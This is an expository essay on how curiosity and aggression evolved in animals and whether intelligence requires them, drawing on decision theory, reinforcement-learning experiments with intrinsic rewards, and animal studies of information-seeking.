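# The evolution of curiosity and aggression, and whether intelligence requires them

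## What curiosity, aggression and intelligence mean, and how one could require another

Curiosity and aggression accompany intelligence in many animals, including humans. Curiosity is a motive to gain information for its own sake, beyond any use the animal foresees for it. Aggression is behaviour directed at harming or threatening another individual. Because these traits so often occur with intelligence, people ask whether a mind could learn, plan and solve problems of every sort without being curious or aggressive. Biologists face this question when they study how animal minds evolved. So do people who speculate about life on other planets or build learning machines, since those minds may not share our evolutionary history. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because researchers use each of the words "curiosity", "aggression" and "intelligence" in several ways, and "requires"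 has at least four meanings.

Raccoons are a good example of apparent curiosity. Hannah Griebling and Sarah Benson-Amram, of the University of British Columbia (UBC), gave captive raccoons a box with nine entrances, some easy to open and some hard, and a single marshmallow inside. According to UBC's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026), the animals often ate the marshmallow, then kept opening other entrances within the same 20-minute trial. *The raccoon raiding your garbage bin might just be solving a puzzle* (Benson-Amram and Griebling, 2026) points out that they could see and feel that the box held no second marshmallow. When the latches got harder, the raccoons favoured one reliable solution but still tried others.

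An example of aggression comes from the Scottish island of Rum, where red deer stags compete for females every September and October. A stag weighs around 330 pounds and has antlers that can pierce. About 6% of the stags that fight are permanently injured each year, according to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, and roaring contests, in which two stags stand apart and take turns roaring, settle about half of disputes. Tim Clutton-Brock, a zoologist who studied these deer from the 1970s, told the interviewer Hari Sridhar in 2016 that it was in the stags' interest to avoid fighting whenever possible.

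### Exploration and curiosity

Exploration is behaviour that gathers information about something unknown, whatever the motive. A thirsty antelope that searches a strange valley for water is exploring, and it will probably stop when it finds some. Curiosity is one possible motive for exploration. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, found no single accepted definition of curiosity, but it found growing agreement that curious behaviour seeks or reacts to information and does not aim at completing a task.

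By that standard the raccoons are a borderline case. Griebling and her colleagues call the behavior "information foraging", and Scientific American's *Raccoons will solve puzzles just for fun* explains that the animals may be learning the other latches in case they meet the same situation again. A raccoon is curious if it simply likes opening things, but if it does so because it foresees that later use, it is foraging for future needs. Griebling concedes that "we can't know what they're thinking; we can only measure their behavior", though she suspects some intrinsic motivation.

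The experiment's design slightly favours her suspicion. The researchers never locked the entrance a raccoon already knew, so finding a second one gave it no advantage in the next trial. Still, a raccoon that had learned elsewhere that entrances tend to get blocked might well want another way in.

Boredom can also be mistaken for curiosity. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne separated exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom, and he doubted that the second kind had much to do with curiosity. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) recounts that later writers called it "diversive curiosity" anyway. A bored animal that wants any stimulation, and would be as happy with a familiar toy, is not seeking information, so it is not curious in the sense used here.

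### What counts as aggression

Taken literally, "behaviour directed at harming another individual" covers a fox killing a rabbit. Ethologists (biologists who study animal behaviour) traditionally excluded predation, reasoning that a predator attacks to get food and an aggressor attacks to counter a competitor. Some recent classifications include it as "predatory aggression". In *Killing behaviors in rodents*, d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues (2026) think the old distinction still holds under the new label, and they list ten differences. A predator approaches by stealth and wants to keep its target close, while an aggressor often threatens first and wants its target gone. Submission can stop an aggressive attack but makes a predatory one more likely to succeed. The narrower definition suits the question about intelligence better, since an intelligent animal that eats other animals need not be hostile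 to anyone.

Grasshopper mice are hard to classify as hunters or aggressors, because they kill other rodents that enter their territory and then often eat them. d'Isa and colleagues argue that this killing is mainly aggression. In one study, the droppings of every wild grasshopper mouse sampled contained insects, but only 3% contained small mammals, although other rodents are plentiful where these mice live. Grasshopper mice also advertise their presence with howls and scent, which would hinder hunting. The strongest evidence is that fluprazine, a drug that reduces aggression, inhibited their killing of house mice but not of crickets. The killing could still serve both purposes, since the meal may be part of the benefit.

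Competition is broader than aggression, because two animals compete whenever both need something scarce, even if neither attacks. The black-striped mouse, for example, copes with the bigger yellow-necked mouse by dodging it or being active at different hours. The howls of grasshopper mice are harder to classify. When researchers played recordings of them, deer mice became worse at finding food, even with no grasshopper mouse nearby. This would be aggression at a distance if the howl works as a threat.

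Dominance is priority over others in access to resources or mates, whether an animal wins it by fighting or by other means. Biologists usually infer it from contests. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* (Vermande and Sterck, 2020), a comparison of children with other primates, describes a dominance relationship as one where aggressive encounters produce a predictable winner and loser. Once both animals know the likely result, the subordinate may leave a fruit tree when the dominant one arrives. This is a borderline case of aggression because neither animal threatens the other, but the priority rests on earlier fights.

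An animal can also gain priority by having something that others cannot take by force, which primatologists call leverage. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* gives special knowledge and control over mating opportunities as examples. So evidence that high-ranking animals are clever would not by itself show that aggressive animals are clever.

Assertiveness means pressing one's own needs while respecting other people's. *The Role of Prosocial Behavior, Aggression, and Assertiveness in Explaining Cyberbullying Victimization* treats aggression and assertiveness as different responses to the same conflict, both of which defend one's own rights, though only aggression violates the rights of others. Some clinical researchers blur this distinction by speaking of "constructive aggression". In *Inhibition of the Constructive Aggression Behavioral System (CABS)*, the term refers to an innate disposition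 to assert one's own interests, without assertiveness's strong emphasis on other people's boundaries. A woman who refuses to let a stranger push ahead of her in a queue might be exercising it. However forceful she is, she is not being aggressive in the sense used here unless she harms or threatens him.

### Intelligence as an ability

The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, reports that intelligence has no generally agreed definition either. Her working definition is cognitive ability, roughly the ability to solve problems with a nervous system, though she allows exceptions such as machines. Biologists tend to call an animal more intelligent when its behaviour is more flexible and its problem-solving more general. General intelligence, then, is the ability to learn and achieve goals across many kinds of environment, and it comes in degrees.

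Dornhaus's example of bees shows what "general" adds to "intelligence". Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus. They hatch knowing what its flowers look like and how to handle them, so they waste little time and make few mistakes. A young bumble bee has to learn what a flower is, which can take quite a while, but it can learn to get food from any type of flower and from many of the tunnels and mazes that scientists build. The specialist is probably better at feeding from its cactus, but the bumble bee is more generally intelligent because it can cope where the specialist's inborn routine would be useless.

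This definition refers to goals without specifying which ones. On a rival view, a mind's motives are part of its intelligence. Ady and colleagues lean toward this view when they call curiosity "a facet of intelligence", though only in passing. A reasonable argument for it is that what a mind can do depends on what it has learned, which depends on what it chose to examine. A creature with a superb memory and no interest in anything would never solve a problem, so it would be odd to call it intelligent.

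The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some motive, but not that the motive must be curiosity, since hunger also gets animals to look at things. It gives no reason to think that intelligence requires aggression. Including curiosity in the definition of intelligence would also settle whether intelligence requires curiosity without any evidence from animals. The best reason to define intelligence as an ability is that this leaves the question open.

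### Why a trait evolved and what sets it off

Natural selection occurs because living things reproduce, differ from one another, and pass some of their differences on to their offspring. Heritable variants whose bearers leave more offspring therefore become more common. An individual's fitness is its success in leaving offspring compared with others in the population. Health and strength matter to fitness only insofar as they affect this success. Being good for the species does not make a trait spread, and Dornhaus notes that species can even evolve themselves into extinction.

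"Why do stags fight?" can mean either why the behaviour evolved or what triggers it in a particular stag. Fighting probably evolved because stags that won females fathered more calves. The triggers include a rival in view and testosterone, which peaks just before the rut, the mating season. The stag need not want calves or know that mating produces them.

The raccoon's fiddling with latches may likewise have evolved because it often enough led to food, but that doesn't mean the raccoon at the box is thinking of food. People who confuse why a behavior evolved with what motivates the animal wrongly conclude that curiosity must be disguised self-interest because it is useful.

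Some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error, help separate these questions. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action. A reward is a signal that marks an outcome as good, so the agent comes to favour the actions that led to it. Modirshanechi and colleagues call gains and penalties in an experiment, such as food, extrinsic rewards. Intrinsic rewards are built-in rewards for activities such as exploring, and can come from novelty or surprise. Both kinds of reward are distinct from fitness, because selection shapes what an animal finds rewarding over many generations, while those rewards shape its policy within one lifetime.

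### Drives and calculated behaviour

A drive is a standing motive that leads an agent to act without calculating the benefit each time. In calculated behaviour, the agent works out an action's likely results and acts if they look good enough.

A drive and a calculation can produce the same act. One raccoon might open a latch because it finds opening latches rewarding, while another opens it after estimating how much better it could do later with the knowledge. That expected improvement is called the value of information. To tell the two raccoons apart, an experimenter would have to make the knowledge obviously worthless. The calculating raccoon should then stop, while the driven one should carry on for at least a while.

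Attacks similarly divide into those triggered by anger or fear and those an agent plans because it expects to benefit. An agent with no aggressive drive might still threaten someone when a threat is the easiest way to get something, and an agent with no curiosity might still run experiments all day. So even if intelligence does not require either drive, it may still require the behaviour.

### Four senses of "requires"

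The claim that intelligence requires curiosity might be conceptual, meaning that curiosity is part of what intelligence is, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Experiments can't directly test this kind of claim. A coherent description of an intelligent mind without curiosity would refute it, even if nobody had ever found such a mind.

People who say intelligence requires curiosity might mean it functionally, so that no intelligent mind can work without curiosity, regardless of how the words are defined. A single intelligent mind without curiosity would disprove this claim, and a long run of failures to build or find one would support it.

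The developmental claim is that a mind needs curiosity to become intelligent. It could be true even if the functional claim were false. Perhaps a child has to be curious to learn much, while an adult who has lost all curiosity can still reason well with what he knows.

Another claim is historical, that evolution needed curiosity to produce intelligence. Evidence for it has to come from the record of life on Earth, which contains few cases of high intelligence. Many animals solve problems flexibly, but Dornhaus regards human-like intelligence as unique to one species, which would leave no other case to compare it with.

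Her explanation of the human brain shows how intelligence could require something historically but not functionally. She thinks ordinary selection for survival skills is insufficient and proposes that sexual selection may be the most plausible cause. On this account, our ancestors preferred clever mates, and the brain grew much as the peacock's tail did. If she is right, and no other route led to minds like ours, human intelligence required choosy mates in order to evolve, even though a person with no interest in sex can still do algebra. The same could be true of aggression. If fighting between rivals turned out to have driven the growth of primate brains, that would support the historical claim but leave open whether an intelligent mind needs to be aggressive now.

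## Why seeking information pays, and why evolution made it a drive

An animal that explores loses time it could spend eating, burns energy, and may walk into a predator. Natural selection could favour exploration only if what animals learned from it made up, on average, for these losses. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to work out when the learning would make up for them.

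### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best choice an agent can make after learning something, minus the expected value of the best choice it can make now. An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose an animal feeds in a patch that gives 5 units of food a day. A nearby patch it has never visited gives 10 units a day with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives 2. The new patch has an expected yield of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 units a day, so an animal that had to pick one patch now and keep it for life should stay where it is.

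If the animal could learn the new patch's yield without spending time or energy, it would move in the one case out of five where the patch is rich, and stay otherwise. Its expected yield would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 units a day, so the information is worth 1 unit a day. All of that value comes from the case where the information changes the animal's decision. If the new patch could never give more than 4 units, knowing its yield would be worth nothing, because the animal would stay whatever it learned.

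Usually the animal has to spend a day in the new patch to learn how good it is. That day gives 3.6 units on average, 1.4 fewer than the 5 it would get in the old patch. From the next day on, the animal keeps whichever patch is better and averages 6 units. Over N days it can expect 3.6 + 6(N − 1) = 6N − 2.4 units, against 5N if it never explores. Exploring is therefore better on average when at least three days remain. It loses 0.4 units over two days, but gains 0.6 over three and 27.6 over thirty.

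Exploration can be a good policy even though most trips fail, as long as the benefits of the rare successes last long enough. In this example, four out of five explorers find a poor patch and come home 3 units down, so someone watching one of them would probably conclude that it had wasted its day.

The example is a simple case of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Exploiting means using the best known option, which takes time away from finding a better one. An animal that only exploits may live on 5 units a day beside a patch that gives 10, but if it always explores, it never stays to feed at the good patches it finds. Other things being equal, exploration is worth more to the young because they have longer to use what they find. It can become worthwhile again later if the patches change and old knowledge goes out of date.

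### When looking can be fatal

So far the worst that could happen was a poor day's feeding. Now suppose that the first visit to the new patch kills the animal with probability d, and that a dead animal forfeits everything, including that day's food. Exploring is then worth (1 − d)(6N − 2.4), which exceeds 5N only if

d < 1 − 5N / (6N − 2.4).

With ten days left, the explorer expects 57.6 units if it survives and the animal that stays expects 50, so exploring is the better choice only if the risk of death is below about 13%. With three days left, the limit is about 4%. With more days left the limit rises, but never above about 17%, because even with unlimited time the explorer would average only 6 units a day, compared with 5 for the animal that stays.

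This is why selection can favour fear of novelty as well as attraction to it. Where new places and new foods often kill, an animal that avoids them will tend to leave more offspring than one that investigates everything. The best policy also depends on what the animal has to lose. If it would starve by staying in a failing patch, a much greater risk is worth taking. An animal can often lower d by looking from a distance before it approaches, so it may do well to be both afraid of novelty and attracted to it.

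### Why an animal would not just calculate

To do this arithmetic, the animal would need to know what the new patch might yield, how likely each yield is, how dangerous the visit is and how long it has left to live. Real animals know few of these things. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. An animal that picks one of ten patches each day for ten days has ten billion possible sequences of visits, before counting what it might find on each visit.

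An animal can't estimate probabilities if it doesn't know what its options are. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. He would need to push a chair to the furniture and climb it, but he can't yet stand, and to him a chair is only an obstacle. He can't think of the plan, let alone estimate how likely it is to succeed. If he tries only to get closer to the sweets, he will end up at the foot of the furniture, reaching up. Oudeyer calls this sort of reward deceptive because each small improvement leads away from the solution.

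The baby would do better to forget the sweets and play. Over the following months he learns to walk, push things and climb, and then he can easily reach the sweets. He doesn't have to foresee that any of this will help. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, similarly treat human curiosity as an adaptation to an open-ended world, where there is practically no limit to what one might do or observe.

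In a 2017 experiment that Oudeyer describes, Forestier and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a robot. The robot could push a joystick that moved a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that was out of the robot's reach. Rewarding the robot only for moving the ball would have been nearly useless, because random arm movements hardly ever touch the joystick in the right way. The researchers instead had the robot set itself many goals and spend its time on those where it was improving fastest. Practising hand movements led it to the joystick, then to the crane, and after a few hours to the ball.

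The set-up favoured curiosity, because each skill the robot could learn led towards the next. If the joysticks had controlled only a lamp, practising with them would not have helped the robot with the ball. But the experiment shows that an agent can solve a problem by ignoring it for a while and practising other skills, without needing to estimate how useful that practice will be.

In the same way, an animal with a drive to explore doesn't have to do the calculation. An animal that likes unfamiliar places will sometimes visit one when it should have stayed at home. Over many generations, though, animals that like novelty too much die or go hungry, and those that like it too little miss the rich patches. Selection can therefore adjust the strength of the liking to the usual harms and benefits of exploring, even though no individual works them out.

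### Why hunger does not explain exploration

Animals might instead learn to like exploring, in which case evolution would only have needed to supply hunger. An animal that keeps finding food in new places might come to enjoy new places, much as a dog comes to enjoy the sound of its bowl.

The psychologist Clark Hull held a theory of this kind in the 1940s and 1950s. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes it as one of the most influential theories of motivation in psychology. In Hull's theory, needs such as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain create primary drives, and behaviour that reduces a drive becomes more likely in future. Anything that regularly comes before a drive is reduced also becomes rewarding, a process called secondary reinforcement. Hull's term "drive" is narrower than "standing motive", because each of his primary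 drives comes from a bodily need.

Several observations did not fit. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. He concluded that they had a drive to manipulate things, and his paper seems to have been the first to use the term "intrinsically motivated". Other researchers found that under certain conditions hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar just to look out of a window.

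Hull's theory could still account for these animals if exploring had led to food earlier in their lives. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings food or comfort. Second, a learned reward loses its appeal unless the original reward follows it at least occasionally, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no such reward follows. Berlyne reached the same conclusion in 1966.

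These are good reasons to think the motive is built in, but they don't establish that it is a motive for information. Harlow's monkeys may have simply enjoyed working the latches, and the rats may have wanted different surroundings.

### Which rewards evolution should favour

If the liking for exploration is inborn, it remains to explain how selection could have favoured it over a simple liking for food. Singh and colleagues studied this by treating evolution as a search for a good reward function. A reward function is the rule that fixes which events an agent finds rewarding, and how much. They define the best one as

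$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

A is an agent with particular senses and a particular way of learning, and R_A is the set of reward functions it could have. An agent with one of these functions, r_A, lives in an environment E, drawn at random from P(E), the distribution of environments it might be born into. The agent learns from its rewards throughout its life, and h is the history of that life. F(h) is the agent's fitness, for example the number of children it has. 𝔼 is the expected value, so the formula averages fitness over many lives and environments. The optimal reward function, r_A*, has the highest average.

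One candidate rewards fitness itself, for example by rewarding an agent only when it has a child. Because the set includes this candidate, the best reward function in the set can never do worse than this one. The researchers ran two computer experiments to find out whether another reward function would do better, and what it would reward.

In one, a simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in different corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one time step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it then. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Every meal added one point of fitness. The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions, averaging results over 200 sampled environments. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes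 were empty for the first half.

In both versions, the best reward function combined a large reward for eating with a smaller incentive for opening boxes, and it led to higher fitness than the best function that rewarded only eating. Where food was always available, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, compared with 0.7 or 0.3 for eating. Where the boxes started out empty, the usual penalty for hunger was 0.05, and opening a box reduced it to 0.01. That was enough to make the agent practise opening boxes during the 10,000 steps when none held food, so it was ready when food appeared.

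The incentive also changed how the agent fed. With the best reward function, it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited by one box for it to close. Some other reward functions made opening boxes so attractive that agents kept both open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

This is a weak example of curiosity. The agent got a reward for opening a box no matter how familiar the box had become, so the reward encouraged handling things more than learning about them. The researchers also chose how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would usually benefit the agent.

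The other experiment comes closer to exploration. An agent lived for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing on it. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent's reward function could combine a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from the previous step therefore earned no novelty reward, while repeating one last taken ten steps earlier earned 0.9.

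The best combination gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Across 200 sampled environments, agents with these rewards ate an average of about 409 worms in a lifetime. Agents that moved at random ate about 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one.

An agent rewarded only for food nearly starved. It planned using a model of its world learned from experience, but the model used only what the agent could observe at that moment and kept no record of where it had already looked. The model therefore kept predicting worms where the agent had found them before, and the agent got stuck. Adding the novelty reward pushed the agent to check the corridors in turn.

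So the taste for novelty made up for a missing memory. An agent that remembered which corridors it had just searched would presumably have gained much less from it. Singh and colleagues think a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, and that valuing things like eating and sex for their own sake helps only agents without that understanding. This argument counts against the view that intelligence requires curiosity, since it suggests that an agent that could calculate well enough could manage without it.

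An earlier experiment suggests that ordinary appetites have the same origin as curiosity. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put food in one corner of a similar grid and water in another. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best one that rewarded only eating also penalised thirst. Too large a penalty was harmful because it made the agent neglect food in favour of water. Thirst, usually considered a basic bodily need, was useful here only as a means to eating, just as opening boxes was. The researchers conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness.

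These experiments show that a built-in reward for something other than fitness can produce more fitness, but they don't reconstruct what happened in any real species. The researchers decided beforehand which features a reward could depend on, then tried out reward functions one after another and picked the best, with no inheritance or mutation. Nothing in their grids could kill an explorer, so the search did not favor a fear of novelty. Singh and colleagues do say that exploration helps survival when it is "appropriately cautious".

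### What a curious agent should find rewarding

"Reward exploration" is still a vague instruction because it doesn't specify what the agent's brain or program should measure. Researchers who build learning programs have tried several measures, and some fail in ways that would also matter to an animal.

Novelty is the easiest to measure. A program can count its visits to each situation and add a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2026) gives a standard version, in which the total reward for a situation is r + β/√n, where r is the ordinary reward, n is the number of visits so far, and β sets how much novelty counts. By the fourth visit the bonus is half what it was on the first, and by the hundredth it is a tenth. The rationale is that an agent should be as optimistic about a situation as its ignorance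 allows, and each visit makes it less ignorant.

Another option is to reward prediction error. The agent predicts what will happen next and gets a larger reward the more wrong it is. This sends it to places where it can't yet predict what will happen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as their only reward. The better of two versions scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The programs also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

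This method probably works better in games than it would elsewhere because, as Burda and colleagues point out, designers lay out games so that seeking new things leads to progress. Even so, in a few games, including Ice Hockey, a curious program did worse than random play.

A deeper problem with rewarding prediction error is that some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. The usual example is a television that shows random images. Every image is a surprise, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching forever, even though it learns nothing.

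Burda and colleagues added such a television to a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Before they added it, programs without curiosity never reached the farthest room, while programs with a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. With a television whose channel they could change, the curious programs learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually reached the room reliably.

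Animals live among similar things, such as ripples on a stream and leaves in the wind, which are hard to predict in detail. An animal that found prediction error rewarding might watch them until it got hungry, whereas a program with no other motive would have nothing to make it stop. But the wasted hours would still leave the animal with less food and in more danger, so we would expect selection to favour a reward more selective than prediction error alone.

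A reward for information gain avoids the trap in principle, because it depends on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, not on how surprising the observation is. Suppose you find a coin and consider every possible bias equally likely. If the first toss is a head, your estimate of the chance of heads moves from 1/2 to 2/3. After 98 tosses, half of them heads, one more head moves it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. You are no better at guessing the next toss than when you started, so your prediction error hasn't shrunk, but you have almost nothing left to learn about the coin.

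The drawback is that an agent must track all its beliefs and how certain it is of each. Oudeyer objects that the calculation soon becomes intractable, and that it assumes the learner knows every hypothesis from the start, whereas a baby may never have thought of climbing a chair.

Learning progress is a substitute that is easier to compute. As Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, it rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error, not for making correct predictions. The agent therefore earns nothing from something it has mastered or from random noise, since its predictions can't improve on either. Oudeyer hypothesizes that human curiosity works roughly like this, which would lead a child to practise whatever she is improving at fastest and move on when the improvement levels off. She would move from easy skills to harder ones without anyone planning the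 order.

Progress is hard to measure reliably, however. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. In half the cells, the program saw a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which it could learn. In the other half, it saw a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how badly each program predicted the learnable half. The table gives averages over five runs.

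| What earned reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells with few previous visits | 5.59 |
| Learning progress after a single update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error beyond what seems unavoidable | 1.86 |

A program that predicted medium grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The program rewarded for prediction error did no better, because it moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there.

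More surprisingly, the learning-progress program did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang measured progress as the program's error on one observation before learning from it, minus its error on the same observation afterwards. A single comparison is a very noisy estimate of how much remains to be learned. Random movement was also unusually effective here because the grid had no walls blocking access to the learnable half.

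The winning program, which Bhaskara and Wang designed, separately estimated how much error would remain in each cell after all possible learning, and earned reward only for error above that level. In the last 5,000 steps it spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. It has so far succeeded only in this small world, which its designers built to contain exactly the problem it solves. The poor result for one-step progress does not refute Oudeyer's hypothesis, which concerns progress that a learner tracks over longer stretches of practice. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) distinguishes learning progress as an abstract target from the imperfect signals that stand in for it.

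Even a perfect measure of learning progress would differ from the value of information. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) interprets the prediction-error reward as a rough estimate of that value, and the television as a case where the estimate is badly wrong, because watching it never helps the agent choose better. Rewarding learning progress avoids that mistake, but an animal could still make steady progress at memorising the pebbles in a stream bed and never use what it learned. An inborn reward for learning can be worth having despite such waste, if enough of what the animal learns turns out to matter.

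## How curiosity has been tested in animals and children

An experimenter can test whether an animal wants information for its own sake by offering it information it can't use. Wyckoff tried this with pigeons around 1951. Pecking a white key brought food every 30 seconds during some periods and nothing during others, with no warning of the change. The pigeons could also step on a pedal, which turned the key red when pecking would bring food and green when it wouldn't. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pigeons readily learned to press the pedal, even though it had no effect on the food.

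The information was slightly useful, since a pigeon that saw a green key could peck less. Researchers now use a stricter test, the non-instrumental choice task, in which the animal receives information only after it is too late to act on it.

### Choosing to know early

Ajuwon and colleagues ran a version with rats. A rat began each trial by pressing a lever at the back of its box, and two more levers then came out at the front. When it pressed one of these, both withdrew. Ten seconds later, it received four sugar pellets on half of the trials and nothing on the other half, whichever lever it had chosen.

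The levers differed only in what the rat heard while it waited. After the informative lever, food always followed one sound and never followed the other, so the rat could tell straight away whether food was coming. After the uninformative lever, the rat also heard one of two sounds, but food followed each one only half the time. On some trials only one lever came out, so that every rat gained experience with both.

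By then the rat has already decided, so the information is of no use to it. A rat that cared only about food should have no preference between the levers, and should avoid the informative one if it gave even slightly less food.

Most of the animals that researchers have tested prefer the informative option. *To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, found this preference in humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings. Goldfish show no preference, and the review found no data on any invertebrate.

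Rats will give up at least 20% of their food to learn early whether food is coming, but they stop choosing to find out when they would lose much more. Pigeons and starlings still choose the early information when that option gives them one-fifth as much food as the alternative.

The starling figure comes from a test of six birds in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015). The birds chose between an informative option and an uninformative one that gave food half the time. The informative option at first gave food on 20% of trials, and the birds chose it almost every time. Their preference stayed just as strong when the researchers cut this to 15% and then 10%. At 5% the birds still chose it about 75% of the time on average, but they varied so much that this could have been chance. (A later paper on goldfish cites the 5% result as a significant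 preference, which the original statistics don't support.) When the informative option never gave food, the birds stopped choosing it.

The starlings had understood the signals. When the researchers let them choose directly between signals, the birds picked the one for certain food over the uncertain ones more than 80% of the time, and hardly ever picked the one for no food.

### News or good news

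A simpler explanation than curiosity is that the signal for food has become attractive through secondary reinforcement. Only the informative option has a signal that always precedes food, so an animal might choose that option just to get the signal.

But the same option also produces a signal that is never followed by food, which should become unattractive. Suppose a signal's appeal equals the chance of food after it. If both options give food half the time, the informative one produces an appeal of 1 on half the trials and 0 on the rest. That averages 0.5, the same as the uninformative option. The animal will prefer the informative option only if the food signal attracts it more than the no-food signal deters it. According to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, most explanations of this sort assume that the animal ignores the no-food signal. It then compares 1 with 0.5 however rare the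 food signal is, which would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when food became rarer.

Signals that no food is coming can help to separate the two explanations. A curious animal should seek them out, because they resolve its uncertainty just as well as signals that food is on its way. An animal that is after good news should make no effort to get them.

Pigeons do badly on this test. In several experiments, most from the 1970s, they stopped working for a signal that could only bring bad news, and the curiosity explanation fell out of favour as a result. Hunger seems to matter too. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, hungry pigeons preferred getting food sooner to getting information sooner, and had no preference after the researchers fed them. Pigeons' preference for early news is therefore strong evidence that animals will give something up for useless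 signals, but weak evidence of curiosity.

Rats do better, and will learn to prefer an informative option even when its only distinctive sound signals that no food is coming. Ajuwon and colleagues divided 24 rats into three groups. After pressing the informative lever, the first group heard one sound if food was coming and another if it was not. The second group heard only the food sound, with silence when no food was coming, and the third heard only the no-food sound, with silence before food. By the end of the experiment, the three groups chose the informative lever 99.8%, 98.8% and 90% of the time respectively.

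But silence can also be a signal. The rats in the group that heard only bad news had their heads in the food tray for about 1.8 of the ten silent seconds before food, compared with 0.7 seconds during the bad-news sound. They had evidently learned that silence meant food, so silence may have become their good news. This group also developed its preference much more slowly, which is hard to explain if rats value only information, since either sound, by its presence or absence, fully reveals whether food is coming. The rats may want both information and good news. Their results show that the preference doesn't require a conspicuous signal for food, but they can't show that it requires curiosity.

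Another test varies how uncertain the outcome is. Curiosity should increase with uncertainty, because there is more to find out. One experiment with pigeons found this pattern, but another did not. The best evidence comes from *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which tested 565 people and four monkeys on similar tasks. Each option was a gamble with four possible payoffs, shown as stacks of coins or as bars of different heights. Some gambles revealed the payoff early, and the researchers measured how much reward a player would give up for this early information.

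People gave up about one cent on average, or 17% of a typical payoff, to learn a gamble's result early. One of the monkeys gave up a similar share of its juice. All four monkeys gave up more juice for news about uncertain payoffs than about certain ones. The early news did not help them get ready to drink, because they saw the result shortly before the juice came whichever gamble they had chosen.

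People paid 1.06 cents when the payoff was uncertain, but they also paid 0.72 cents when all four possible payoffs were the same, so there was nothing to learn. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money was coming. If so, about two-thirds of what people paid had little to do with reducing uncertainty. The monkeys' results are also less decisive than they look. The best payoff is higher when payoffs are more spread out, so an animal that only liked good news might also pay more for news about uncertain gambles.

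Monkeys also seek information unconnected with any upcoming reward, which is stronger evidence of curiosity. The Ajuwon review cites an experiment in which macaques wanted to know what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and another in which monkeys learned to move their eyes to bring up new pictures instead of familiar ones, with no extra reward. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that macaques look longest at moderately surprising events. Such a preference would keep them from getting stuck watching a television that shows random noise. Attraction to a signal for food explains none of these results, and Ajuwon and colleagues consider the rhesus macaque the most convincing case of humanlike curiosity in another species.

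### Why a bird might pay for useless news

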